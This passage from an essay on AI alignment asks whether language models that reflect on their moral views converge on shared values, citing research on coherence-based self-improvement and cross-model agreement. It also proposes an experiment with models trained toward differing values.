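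Letting the models reflect wouldn't make them independent. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model can become more accurate without being corrected, by making its answers fit together. They conclude that what the model absorbed in pretraining, when it learned to predict text, guides this improvement. If this holds for moral questions, a model that makes its moral views more coherent will tend to bring out views already present in human writing. Two models that did this separately might agree because they were trained on the same texts.

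The values on which the six models agreed are also undemanding, since even a tyrant could be clear, curious and honest about his cruelty. Models differ on harder matters. Geng and colleagues could build their experiment on safety questions and moral dilemmas because models from different companies often disagreed about them. Even in response to Stroganov's prompts, the Claude models and GPT-5.1 commonly acknowledged uncertainty, while the other three rarely did.

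Human influence could still help. If Railton is right that moral and general learning are connected, human writing gives a model plenty of material for both. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), which began as a document for Anthropic's staff, compares what Claude 3 Opus and a typical human being would each want after idealized reflection. Its author thinks the choice between them would be close and would probably pick Claude, but remains very worried about future models. This is one person's judgement. If it is right, that may be because Claude began with motives much like ours, and it wouldn't show where reflection would lead an agent that began with different ones.

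An experiment on moral convergence would need models that start with very different values. Researchers could train one model to care about people, another to care about paperclips and a third to enjoy cruelty, then give all three the same facts, the same arguments and plenty of time to think, without changing their weights again. If the models' behaviour became more alike, and bad arguments didn't have the same effect, that would be some evidence for convergence. It wouldn't be conclusive, because all three would have learned to think from human writing, and the cruel model might have learned a good deal of kindness from it before researchers trained it to be cruel.
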